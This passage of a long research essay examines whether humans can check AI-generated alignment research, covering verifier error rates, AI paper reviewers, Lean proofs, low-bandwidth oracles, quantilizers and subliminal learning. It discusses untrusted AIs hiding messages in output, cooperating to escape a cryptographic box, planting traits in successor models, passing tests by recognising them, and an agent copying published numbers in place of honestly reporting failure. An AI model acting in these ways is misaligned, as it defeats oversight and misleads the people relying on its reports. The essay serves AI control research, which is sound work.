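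Some parts of the work were easy to check. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But rerunning the code would not have exposed the worst problems. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. That conclusion could be wrong even if the numbers were accurate. To catch such a mistake, someone has to understand the question well enough to see what the experiment left out.

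### Inside AI companies

AI companies already depend on work that people have only partly examined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 report that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

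Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve an output without understanding it. Some researchers say they have stopped looking closely. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI has written that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. This is what the software studies would lead one to expect, though one or two remarks don't establish how a whole company works.

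Anthropic's percentages measure shares of work, not how many agents each person oversees. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI, and places Anthropic on the third step and moving towards the fourth. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, other agents start most of them, and people intervene only when something unusual happens. A person responsible for 1,000 agents would have 2.4 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. That might be enough to respond to the occasional alarm, but she could read only about 13 papers a week that take three hours each, even if she did nothing else.

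## How far machine checking can replace human reading

A person who can read only 13 papers a week would get more from that reading if a machine had already filtered out most of the bad papers. The gain depends on how many of the papers are good to begin with and how often the machine is wrong.

### Reviews for each valid result

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of results people must review to find one that is valid. It applies when a checker, such as a language model, examines every result first and passes only some of them to people. Let *p* be the share of results that are valid. The true rejection rate, TNR, is the share of invalid results that the checker throws out. The false rejection rate, FNR, is the share of valid results that it throws out. (The initials stand for the statistical terms "true negative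 rate" and "false negative rate".)

Out of all the results, the checker passes a share *p*(1 − FNR) that are valid and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) that are invalid. People have to review both, so the number of reviews for each valid result is the total divided by the valid share:

*reviews per valid result* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

Suppose agents produce 10,000 results and 1% are valid. Without a checker, people review 100 results for each valid one. A checker that rejects 5% of the valid results and 60% of the invalid ones passes 95 valid results and 3,960 invalid ones, so people review about 43 results for each valid one. If the checker instead rejects 90% of the invalid results, they review about 11.

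| Share of results that are valid | No checker | TNR 60% | TNR 90% | TNR 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 43 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

(The last three columns assume a false rejection rate of 5%.)

A checker saves the most reading when valid results are rare, but their rarity also makes it much harder to build one that lets people stop reading. If 1% of results are valid and the checker rejects 90% of the invalid ones, about 91% of what it passes is still invalid. For 95% of the passed results to be valid, it would have to reject about 99.95% of the invalid ones.

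Nie and colleagues want a checker to keep false rejections below a fixed limit and, within that limit, to reject as many invalid results as it can. Accuracy would be a poor target, because a checker that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time. Putting the limit on false rejections first makes sense in mathematics, where losing a discovery is a serious error and experts will examine whatever passes. In a safety assessment, accepting a false paper is probably worse than losing a sound one, because it could lead people to release a dangerous system, while losing a sound paper wastes some work. Developers should therefore tolerate more false rejections there.

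### Proposing an error and confirming it

Nie and colleagues built a checker called OSVerify on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for a mistake. It consists of an error proposer and an error validator.

The proposer reads the whole solution, then splits it in half and splits each half again. For each piece, it lists possible errors, with the full solution still in context. It includes even doubtful objections, so many are trivial or wrong. The validator judges one objection at a time, deciding whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. OSVerify runs the validator sixteen times on each objection and rejects the solution if any single objection gets enough votes.

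The main baseline was simple voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution sixteen times. One test set, Putnam100, has 108 solutions, 58 of them invalid, to problems from a university mathematics competition. Another, FirstProof-Eval, has 94 solutions, 59 of them invalid, to 20 research problems. The table shows how the model gpt-oss-120b performed with false rejections limited to 5%, and what the formula implies if only 1% of results were valid.

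| Checker | TNR, Putnam100 | Reviews per valid result | TNR, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 65 | 36% | 68 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 32 | 58% | 45 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the validator | 90% | 12 | 62% | 40 |

With a budget of about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41% of the invalid solutions, OSVerify 86%, and the trained version 95%, so the gain does not come just from using more computing power. But the research problems were harder, and even with the best checker there, people would have to do 40 reviews for each valid result.

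Nie and colleagues chose weak models because they wanted to see what happens when a problem is too hard for the checker to solve, and the latest models might have solved the problems themselves. They also withheld the reference solutions. That makes the study more relevant to alignment, where people may one day need to check work by systems more capable than any checker they trust. However, human experts could still tell which solutions were invalid, so the study doesn't show how well OSVerify finds errors that experts would miss.

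The results in the table are also slightly inflated, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using the same solutions they used for the test. When they set it using 100 other Putnam solutions, OSVerify without extra training still rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of the 50 valid ones.

Expert labels can be wrong too. In a third test set, Hard2Verify, PhD-level mathematicians had found no fault in 42 of the solutions. Nie and colleagues re-examined these and concluded that five were invalid, including one that relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Another expert agreed.

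### Mistakes in OpenAI's mathematics

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with leading commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that in all 11, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. They say human experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions still hold once the papers are revised.

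They name neither the papers nor the experts, and nobody outside the project appears to have published a confirmation. They also don't say how many false alarms the checker raised. A checker that raised fifty objections to every paper might find a real mistake in all 11 and still waste a lot of expert time.

OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a paper on the Manin constant, a long-standing problem in number theory. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. One of the paper's authors also worked on OSVerify, so this is not independent confirmation either.

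OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error. In both accounts, the error was found within a day, after OpenAI had published the manuscripts.

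### What other tests of AI reviewers measured

Some tests measure only whether an AI reviewer agrees with people. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an Automated Reviewer that writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. They compared its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS.

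The Automated Reviewer matched the human reviewers' overall score but had the opposite pattern of errors. It accepted 52% of the papers that people had rejected and rejected 17% of those they had accepted. For the human reviewers, these figures were 17% and 52%. An AI reviewer that accepts about half of the papers people reject would be a weak filter.

An AI reviewer can also agree with a conference and still be wrong. You and colleagues argue that AI reviewers should not try to match human scores, since a score records what busy people concluded, often from superficial signs of quality. They would rather have AI run a paper's code or test its claims, and give people evidence they can inspect. A verdict without such evidence is hard to use. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile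 results, and the reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". On its own, that reply shows readers only that two AI systems disagree.

Authors can also learn to please an AI reviewer. In a 2024 NeurIPS trial described by You and colleagues, authors could get past an AI checklist assistant by inventing justifications. Wang and colleagues warn that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt. An agent that revised its work thousands of times against the same checker would have far more chances to adapt than a human author.

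Another way to test AI is to have it repeat an analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human input. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published social science paper's results from its data and code, look for coding errors, and propose further checks. Some papers contained errors the organisers knew about but had not made public.

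The human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91%, and the AI-led teams 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams, so an AI assistant may make reviewers less likely to notice serious mistakes. These events took place in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do. They also point out that a 37% success rate could be useful where nobody would otherwise check the paper.

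AI agents have since become much better at this. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the individual results right and reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex managed 62.1% and 35.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 37%, because the study kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks in which essential material was missing. But ChatGPT's performance in 2024 is clearly no longer a good guide to what agents can do.

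Reproducing a result shows that the code produces the published numbers, but the code may still contain a mistake or address the wrong question. Finding such mistakes is a separate skill, and AI seems to have improved at that too. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 serious, confirmed errors. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched a confirmed error. In a more recent project, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled AI findings (83.2%).

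The second project used different papers and counted a wider range of mistakes, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 83.2% is the share of flagged errors that were real. It doesn't measure how many errors the AI missed, which matters more to anyone who wants to rely on the AI instead of reading the papers. In a survey that the project cites, 49.4% of respondents agreed that AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

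### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

A high rejection rate is reassuring only if the checker and the people who read after it miss different errors. Take the 9,900 invalid results from the earlier example, and suppose the checker and the people would each miss 10% of them. About 99 invalid results will get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 990 will if they miss the same ones. In the second case, the checker would cut people's reading to about a ninth without reducing the number of invalid results they accept.

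If an AI checker has the same weights as the AI author, or similar training, it may miss the same mistakes the author missed. It could still catch careless slips, but its approval would be weaker evidence than approval from a checker that tends to miss different mistakes.

When one model checks the same solution repeatedly, its errors can be strongly correlated. Extra votes can average out random mistakes, but they don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not help the voting method that Nie and colleagues tested. Its true rejection rate went from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Their threshold calculation also implies that all sixteen votes went against at least two of 100 correct Putnam solutions. Even if each vote were a coin toss, sixteen independent votes would all reject a given solution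 only once in 65,536 times.

None of this directly measures how well a model checks its own work. The invalid Putnam100 solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a Qwen model, while the checkers were gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the monitors that read their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A company that uses one model as both author and checker in this way would need to measure how often that model rejects its own errors.

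A checker that shares weights with the model it checks can still be useful, because a model may recognise a mistake when something points to it. Nie and colleagues compared how well gpt-oss-120b judged whole FirstProof-Eval solutions with how well it judged specific objections. It scored 0.68 on solutions and 0.90 on objections, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison is imperfect because human experts labelled the solutions, while GPT-6 Astra decided which objections were right. Still, how people ask a model to look for errors seems to matter a good deal, and they can change that without changing the model.

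What the checker sees also matters. Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code ten tasks that had no valid answer because material was missing. It recognised this every time when it had only the data and code, but only 63.3% of the time when it could also read the original paper, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a checker should still work out its own answer before it sees the author's.

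### Proofs that a small program can check

People can check mathematical proofs with a program that has no training in common with the author. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. An AI may use any method to find the proof, but a small program called the kernel does the final check. People who trust the kernel don't have to trust the AI or read the proof. They need to read only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, as the newsletter writer mvidmar explains, but a reader can easily search for that word.

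If a proof assistant's kernel works correctly, it rejects every faulty proof, so people never have to sort good proofs from bad ones. But it can't accept a sound argument until somebody has translated it into the formal language. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, wrote that translating was often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. People therefore used proof assistants mainly for critical software and hardware, where a mistake would be expensive.

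AI has reduced the work of formalising proofs. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Yet Infobae reports that only about 42% of the main results in the October release came with a Lean formalisation. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and said that only one was formally verified. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been a sensible use of readers' time, since Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign.

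Lean checks the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. Suppose an agent wants to show that an AI system never has more safety failures than its developers permit. It defines the safety margin as permitted failures minus actual failures, and proves that for every system

*permitted* − *actual* ≥ 0

If the agent has defined permitted and actual failures as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof that the margin between them is never negative. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero, and a system with 3 permitted failures and 5 actual ones has a margin of 0 instead of −2. The theorem is true of every system, however dangerous, so it provides no evidence of safety, but a hurried reader would conclude from it that every system is within its limit.

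The proof is correct, so checking it again would not reveal the problem. Someone has to notice what the minus sign means in the statement. The agent should have tried to prove that *actual* ≤ *permitted*, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of that for every system. A theorem can also mislead by assuming something that no real system satisfies. Reading a statement is much quicker than reading a proof, but the reader has to be careful and know the formal language.

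### What alignment research can state formally

Some alignment research is already mathematics. Armstrong and O'Rorke's model of an oracle has precisely defined actions and rewards, so a proof assistant could check theorems about it. Researchers can also state formal requirements for the ordinary software around an AI, and might prove, for instance, that a program passes on only answers from an approved list or that an agent's account cannot open a hidden test file. Sarma and Hay suggest using proof assistants to show that parts of an AI system work correctly.

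A machine-checked proof covers only what its definitions include. If researchers prove that a boxed AI cannot send data over the network, but their description of the machine leaves out a wireless chip, the AI may still be able to send data through that chip even though the proof is valid.

Claims about the AI model itself are harder to check by machine. Researchers can specify that no input from a precisely defined set may produce a forbidden output, although proving this for a large model may be impractical. But they have no agreed formal definition of a hidden aim, or of a test that reliably reveals how a model will behave when the stakes are real. An agent could propose a definition and prove a theorem about it, but people would still have to judge whether the definition captures what worries them. Africa considers this skill scarce in alignment research, and proof assistants do not change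 that.

Agents can rerun an experiment's code and confirm its numbers, and Lean can check any mathematics used to analyse them. Neither can establish whether a model behaved well in a test because it was safe or because it recognised the test, so people still have to judge that.

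## Whether limits on output length protect against harmful research

People can still limit how much choice an AI has over the content of its research when neither they nor machines can fully check it. The low-bandwidth oracle design does this by allowing the AI only a few short answers. A simple inequality shows how much protection this gives and why the protection disappears long before an answer is as long as a paper.

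### What a bit limit guarantees

Suppose people allow *N* answers. Each would do some amount of harm, which may be zero but is never negative, and the average is *h*. A person who picked an answer at random would therefore do an expected harm of *h*. The harms of all the answers add up to *N* × *h*, and no single answer can do more harm than all of them together, so

*harm of the worst answer* ≤ *N* × *h*

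This holds however clever the AI is, because it does not depend on how the AI chooses its answer. A 10-bit answer has 1,024 possibilities. If a random answer would do $5 of damage on average, the worst can do at most $5,120, and only if the other 1,023 are harmless.

For catastrophes, harm is easier to measure as the probability that an answer leads to one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless once *N* reaches 1/*h*. If a random answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, *N* reaches that point at about 20 bits. The table shows how safe a random answer would have to be for the bound to keep the worst answer's risk at or below 1%.

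| Length of answer | Possible answers | Highest acceptable risk from a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 bits | about a million | about 1 in 100 million |
| 15,000 bits (a short paper) | a number some 4,500 digits long | 1 in a number some 4,500 digits long |

A random string of 16,500 letters is almost certainly harmless gibberish, so *h* may well be tiny for a paper. But nobody could show that *h* is small enough to offset such an enormous *N*. Even with short answers, testing a sample is a poor way to estimate *h*. If one answer in a list of 1,024 is catastrophic, a person who inspects half the list has an even chance of missing it.

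The bound also fails if good answers offset bad ones in the average. If half the answers do $10 of harm and half do $10 of good, the average is zero, which would seem to imply that no answer does harm. For the bound to hold, a helpful answer has to count as zero harm, however much good it does.

*N* must account for everything a reader can observe about an answer, including when it arrives. An oracle that can say yes or no at any second within ten minutes has 1,200 possible messages, which is more than 10 bits. In his 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano avoids this by putting a filter between the AI and its users. The filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly the ten-minute mark.

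### Papers, code and datasets

The low-bandwidth design has four conditions, and research meets them to different degrees depending on what an agent produces.

| Condition | Paper | Code | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve every possible answer in advance | No | Only when choosing among existing options | Only when choosing among existing datasets |
| The answer is shorter than any harmful message | Nobody can show this | Rarely, except for small settings | Nobody can show this |
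| The AI cares only about the reward for its current answer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| People settle each result before combining it with others | Rarely | Often, for whatever the tests cover | Rarely, because its effects appear only after training |

Research output is too long to meet the conditions about approved answers and short messages. People can inspect a thousand answers, but not every possible paper. They can still limit an agent to approved answers for small decisions within a project. For example, an agent that chooses one of 16 training speeds and one of 8 existing datasets sends only 7 bits. Datasets themselves, however, are often longer than papers. A dataset with 10,000 entries, each containing three three-digit numbers, can carry about 300,000 bits, 20 times as much as a short paper.

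The length of an AI's output has little to do with whether the AI cares only about its current reward. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asked Armstrong whether he was assuming that the AI would "play nice". He replied that people give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make it episodic.

However, training may not produce the kind of oracle the theory requires. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes say that an oracle probably has to care about one answer at a time to be safe, and that this may be nearly enough. They find it plausible that many training methods would produce such an oracle by default, but they don't know how to make that more likely. They are most hopeful when an oracle's predictions don't affect which questions people ask next. That gives less reason for hope in research, where one result nearly always affects the next question.

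Research often fails the remaining condition because people combine results before verifying any of them. Keeping each message short would not solve this, as with the two oracles that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. If a hundred agents each reported one 10-bit finding, someone who read all the findings together would receive 1,000 bits.

People could restore this condition by establishing whether each finding is right before using it. They can do this for some code, such as a program that sorts a list, by running tests. But a paper about whether a model has hidden aims may remain unsettled for years, and a safety assessment has to combine many such papers before anyone knows which are right.

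### Long answers that leave little choice

An answer's length matters because a longer answer usually gives the AI more possible replies to choose from, but a long answer can also leave it little choice. If people ask for the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, smaller one first, the reply is about 2,048 bits long. Only one reply is correct, and a computer can check it almost instantly by multiplying the factors. If a filter blocks every incorrect reply, the AI can only give the right answer or stay silent, so it has one bit of choice. The bound still applies, with *N* equal to 2 instead of 2^2048.

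Christiano discussed filters of this kind in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also from 2010. He proposed running an untrusted AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program without being able to read it. Only output that passed an automatic test would become readable. The AI could still influence people by choosing which correct answer to give, unless the problem had only one correct answer and people could verify it.

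Most theorems have a great many valid proofs, so a filter that checked only validity would leave the AI room to hide a message. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* therefore suggests letting the filter report a single bit, namely whether the AI has supplied a valid proof that meets the stated requirements. People can still get the whole proof by asking enough questions:

1. They ask for a proof that is 1 bit long, then 2 bits, and so on, using a new AI each time, until one succeeds.
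2. They ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the answer is no, they ask for one that begins with 1.
3. They keep extending the beginning one bit at a time until they have the whole proof.

People reward each AI that finds a suitable proof and destroy each one that doesn't. An AI cannot falsely claim success, because the filter accepts only valid proofs. It can only pretend to fail, and then people destroy it. If every AI cares most about avoiding destruction, people get the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short, rather than a proof that an AI chose.

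At two questions per bit, a 15,000-bit proof would take about 30,000 questions. Christiano also describes a faster method that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. People add random requirements, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, until only one is likely to be left. They can then let an AI send the entire proof, because no other message would meet all the requirements.

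This procedure is more practical than demanding a proof that no shorter proof exists. Christiano thought a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could also prove their proof was the shortest.

Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. Readers had pointed out in the comments that the AIs might cooperate without communicating. Each could refuse to supply an ordinary proof and accept destruction, so that the only proof people received was one that helped a later AI escape. He replied that the AIs would have to care more about an immediate reward than about controlling the world later. The scheme therefore removes the danger of a long answer only if people have already solved the problem of episodic reward.

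A limit on output length also cannot help if a typical solution is dangerous. Christiano gives the example of a world in which almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity. Even if the limit kept the AI from choosing which cure to give, people would almost certainly still get a deadly one.

The scheme fails, but the idea behind it is useful. One commenter described the danger as an AI exploiting an answer's "degrees of freedom besides correctness", and people can estimate how many of these a research task leaves open. An agent that runs a fixed script on fixed data and reports the output has almost no choice, even if the output fills a thousand pages. If it can try eight sets of random numbers and report the best result, it has 3 bits of choice. If it can write any paper it likes about deception in language models, it chooses nearly all of the 15,000 bits. Choosing the random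 numbers and the measures of success in advance is therefore a better precaution than setting a page limit.

Filtering output works only for the parts of a task that somebody can specify and check. Christiano originally wanted a filter that would let out only an AI with a proof that it was friendly to people. He conceded that even stating this formally would be incredibly difficult. No such filter exists for the most important claims in alignment research.

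### Choosing from a trusted source

People may be able to accept long outputs that they cannot specify in advance if the outputs come from a source they already trust. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Jessica Taylor's work on a design called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a source of possible actions, such as the things a person would be likely to do. It ranks these actions by how well they seem to serve a goal and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

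A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth can make any particular action at most ten times as likely as it was under the original source. It therefore can't increase the expected harm more than tenfold. In general,

*expected harm of the choice* ≤ *h* / *q*

where *h* is now the expected harm of an action taken straight from the source. If one in 100,000 papers by trusted researchers would lead to a disaster, a random choice from their best 1% would do so at most once in 1,000 times.

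A 15,000-bit paper from this process has the same guarantee as a one-line answer, because choosing one in a hundred applies only 6.6 bits of selection, whatever the length. The bound for a low-bandwidth oracle is the special case in which the source is a random pick from *N* answers and the AI keeps only the one it ranks highest, so *q* is 1/*N*. In both cases, each extra bit of selection doubles the harm that may result.

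Suppose people ask an AI to reduce deaths from cancer. An AI that looked for the highest score might make people die of something else first. MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to do this, because a person would hardly ever propose it. A quantilizer limits the damage from a badly stated goal by staying fairly close to what people normally do.

Choosing the best of 150 training methods, roughly what Chen and colleagues did for each failure, applies about 7.2 bits of selection. If a trusted source had written all 150 independently, the choice could increase the expected harm at most 150-fold. But AI agents wrote them, so the baseline *h* is the expected harm of what those agents typically produce. Limited selection does not guarantee safety when the source is untrustworthy, because an agent could hide the same flaw in every method and people would get it whichever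 one they chose.

The agents also used earlier scores to decide what to try next, and this repeated selection compounds the risk. If people keep the best tenth of outputs once, the limit on expected harm is 10 times what it would be without selection. If they do so at ten successive steps, the limit rises to 10 billion times. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated situations.

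They are not much use against common mistakes either. If people choose the ten most convincing of 10,000 papers, and 1% of the papers contain a flaw that reviewers miss, all ten could come from the hundred flawed ones. The guarantee is valuable when harmful outputs from the source are extremely rare, as deliberate sabotage would be if the source were an honest researcher. *When to use quantilization* justifies quantilization with the similar assumption that people who describe a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

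Human researchers are the obvious trusted source of drafts, but they have too little time. A model that imitates them could supply a hundred drafts quickly, but people would have to trust the imitation. Even if the imitation were perfect, a quantilizer could only produce papers that human researchers might occasionally have written. Those papers would help greatly with ordinary research, but much less with problems that no human researcher is likely to solve.

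### Code that runs and data that trains other models

All of these limits concern what an AI can do through its choice of output. Discussions of oracles mostly assume that a person reads the answer and decides how to act, but research can also have effects without anyone reading it, as when computers run its code or developers train other models on its data. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* warns that a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move might also be a destructive AI. A person who read only the prediction would not notice this.

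Training data can have effects that are not apparent even to someone who reads all of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that data written by one model can pass on traits unrelated to the data's content, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picks up the love of cats, even though those replies contain only numbers.

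*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen when the two models start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by moving one step east from the starting point. Training on the teacher's data may move the student partly in the same direction. If the student moves a tenth of a step east and a tenth of a step north, its squared distance from the teacher falls from 1 to 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). Because it is now closer to the teacher, it may pick up some of the trait, whatever the data was about.

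Later experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of task. In summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex abilities and behaviours can also pass to a student, though this depends heavily on the experimental setup.

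Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 0.9% when they differed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not require LoRA.

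The evidence on whether traits pass between different models is just as divided. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) failed to pass three animal preferences between two model families. One student named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on the other model's numbers and 2.6% afterward. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training text or even architecture for traits to pass. It studied models before any chat training, which may partly explain the difference.

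Subliminal learning therefore looks real but unreliable. An AI could not depend on it to plant a trait in its successor, but developers can't rule it out. Shortening the dataset would be a weak defence, because picking one trait out of a thousand takes only 10 bits, and the 10,000 lists of numbers in a typical experiment can hold hundreds of thousands of bits.

Filtering is also difficult. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, note that none of the checks tested in earlier work reliably detected or removed a hidden bias from a dataset, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their method compares the data with clean examples to guess what the bias is about. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.83 when they know which model wrote the data and 0.46 when they don't. An AI company would normally know which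 of its models wrote a dataset, so the higher figure may be closer to what it could achieve. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping a record of which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly for bad traits.

Chen and colleagues' ban on training data from the agent itself or any larger model may help, since it blocks the most direct way for an agent to pass on its traits. But many of the permitted methods trained a model on its own answers, and the teacher in the cat experiment can be the student's original model with a different instruction. An agent that chose the instruction might still be able to pass on a trait. Nothing suggests that this happened in Chen and colleagues' study.

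### When one bit decides a release

A limit on output length protects people best when a random answer would do little harm. Naming a random company on a stock exchange is fairly harmless, but a random answer to "Is this system safe to deploy?" could be disastrous.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next system is dangerous, and people will release it if an AI says yes. If they tossed a coin instead, they would have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, so *h* is 5%. With two possible answers, the bound holds but still allows a 10% chance of catastrophe, the same risk as from an AI that always says yes.

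The question also affects whether a bare "yes" could get an oracle released. If people ask the oracle whether to release it, a one-bit "yes" is the harmful message. A cautious user would not ask that question. Rewarding the answer safely would also be hard, since people might have to release the oracle to find out whether the answer was right.

An AI that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can do the same damage by mistake. If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and the AI judges 90% of each kind correctly, it approves 810 safe systems and 10 dangerous ones. About 1.2% of the approved systems are then dangerous, much better than the original 10%. But if all the dangerous systems behave well in tests and the AI relies on those tests, it will approve all 100 along with the 810 safe ones. About 11% of the approved systems will then be dangerous, slightly more than if people had not consulted the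 AI.

People could not tell from a single "yes" which of these situations they were in. A longer answer could at least show that every test depended on the systems not knowing they were being watched. Bowkis and colleagues allow for an overall safety assessment that consists of one AI's judgement. If the new system will also do alignment research, that assessment must address whether the system has hidden aims and also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the next system. A one-bit answer combines the two questions and gives no reasons for either.

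More evidence also gives a hostile AI more chances to mislead its readers, so a longer answer is not always safer. But if the AI is not trying to manipulate anyone, as Bowkis and colleagues assume, a length limit removes evidence and offers little protection. One-bit answers are better suited to decisions that people can easily reverse. For example, if an AI picks the wrong one of two papers for a reviewer to read first, the reviewer loses an afternoon.

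## Ways to reduce what people must read

An AI that picks the first paper for a reviewer saves her little time if she still has to read the rest. Researchers have proposed methods that would save more time without limiting how much agents produce. People could read a condensed version of the research, judge one disputed step in an argument, each see only a short message, or review only part of the output. With each method, people have to trust something they would otherwise have checked.

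### Condensing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers. To measure how much these papers preserve, developers would show them to a separate agent and score how many of the original papers' conclusions it predicts correctly. Developers could then train the condensing agent to raise that score. Bowkis and colleagues propose this as future research and have not tested it.

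Reading five papers instead of a thousand could cut reading time from 3,000 hours to 15, at three hours per paper. Five papers also form only 10 pairs, so people would have far fewer connections to examine.

However, the score measures whether the condensed papers match the originals, and both could be wrong. Suppose a thousand papers each test whether a new model is honest in some situation. In 900 of them the authors conclude that it is, and in 100 that it isn't. All thousand assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and that assumption is false. If the predicting agent makes the same guess about every paper, its score depends on what the condensed papers tell it:

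| What the condensed papers say | Conclusions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The model is honest | 90% |
| The model recognises tests and is probably dishonest | 10% |
| Most of the original papers found the model honest, but it recognises tests | 90% |

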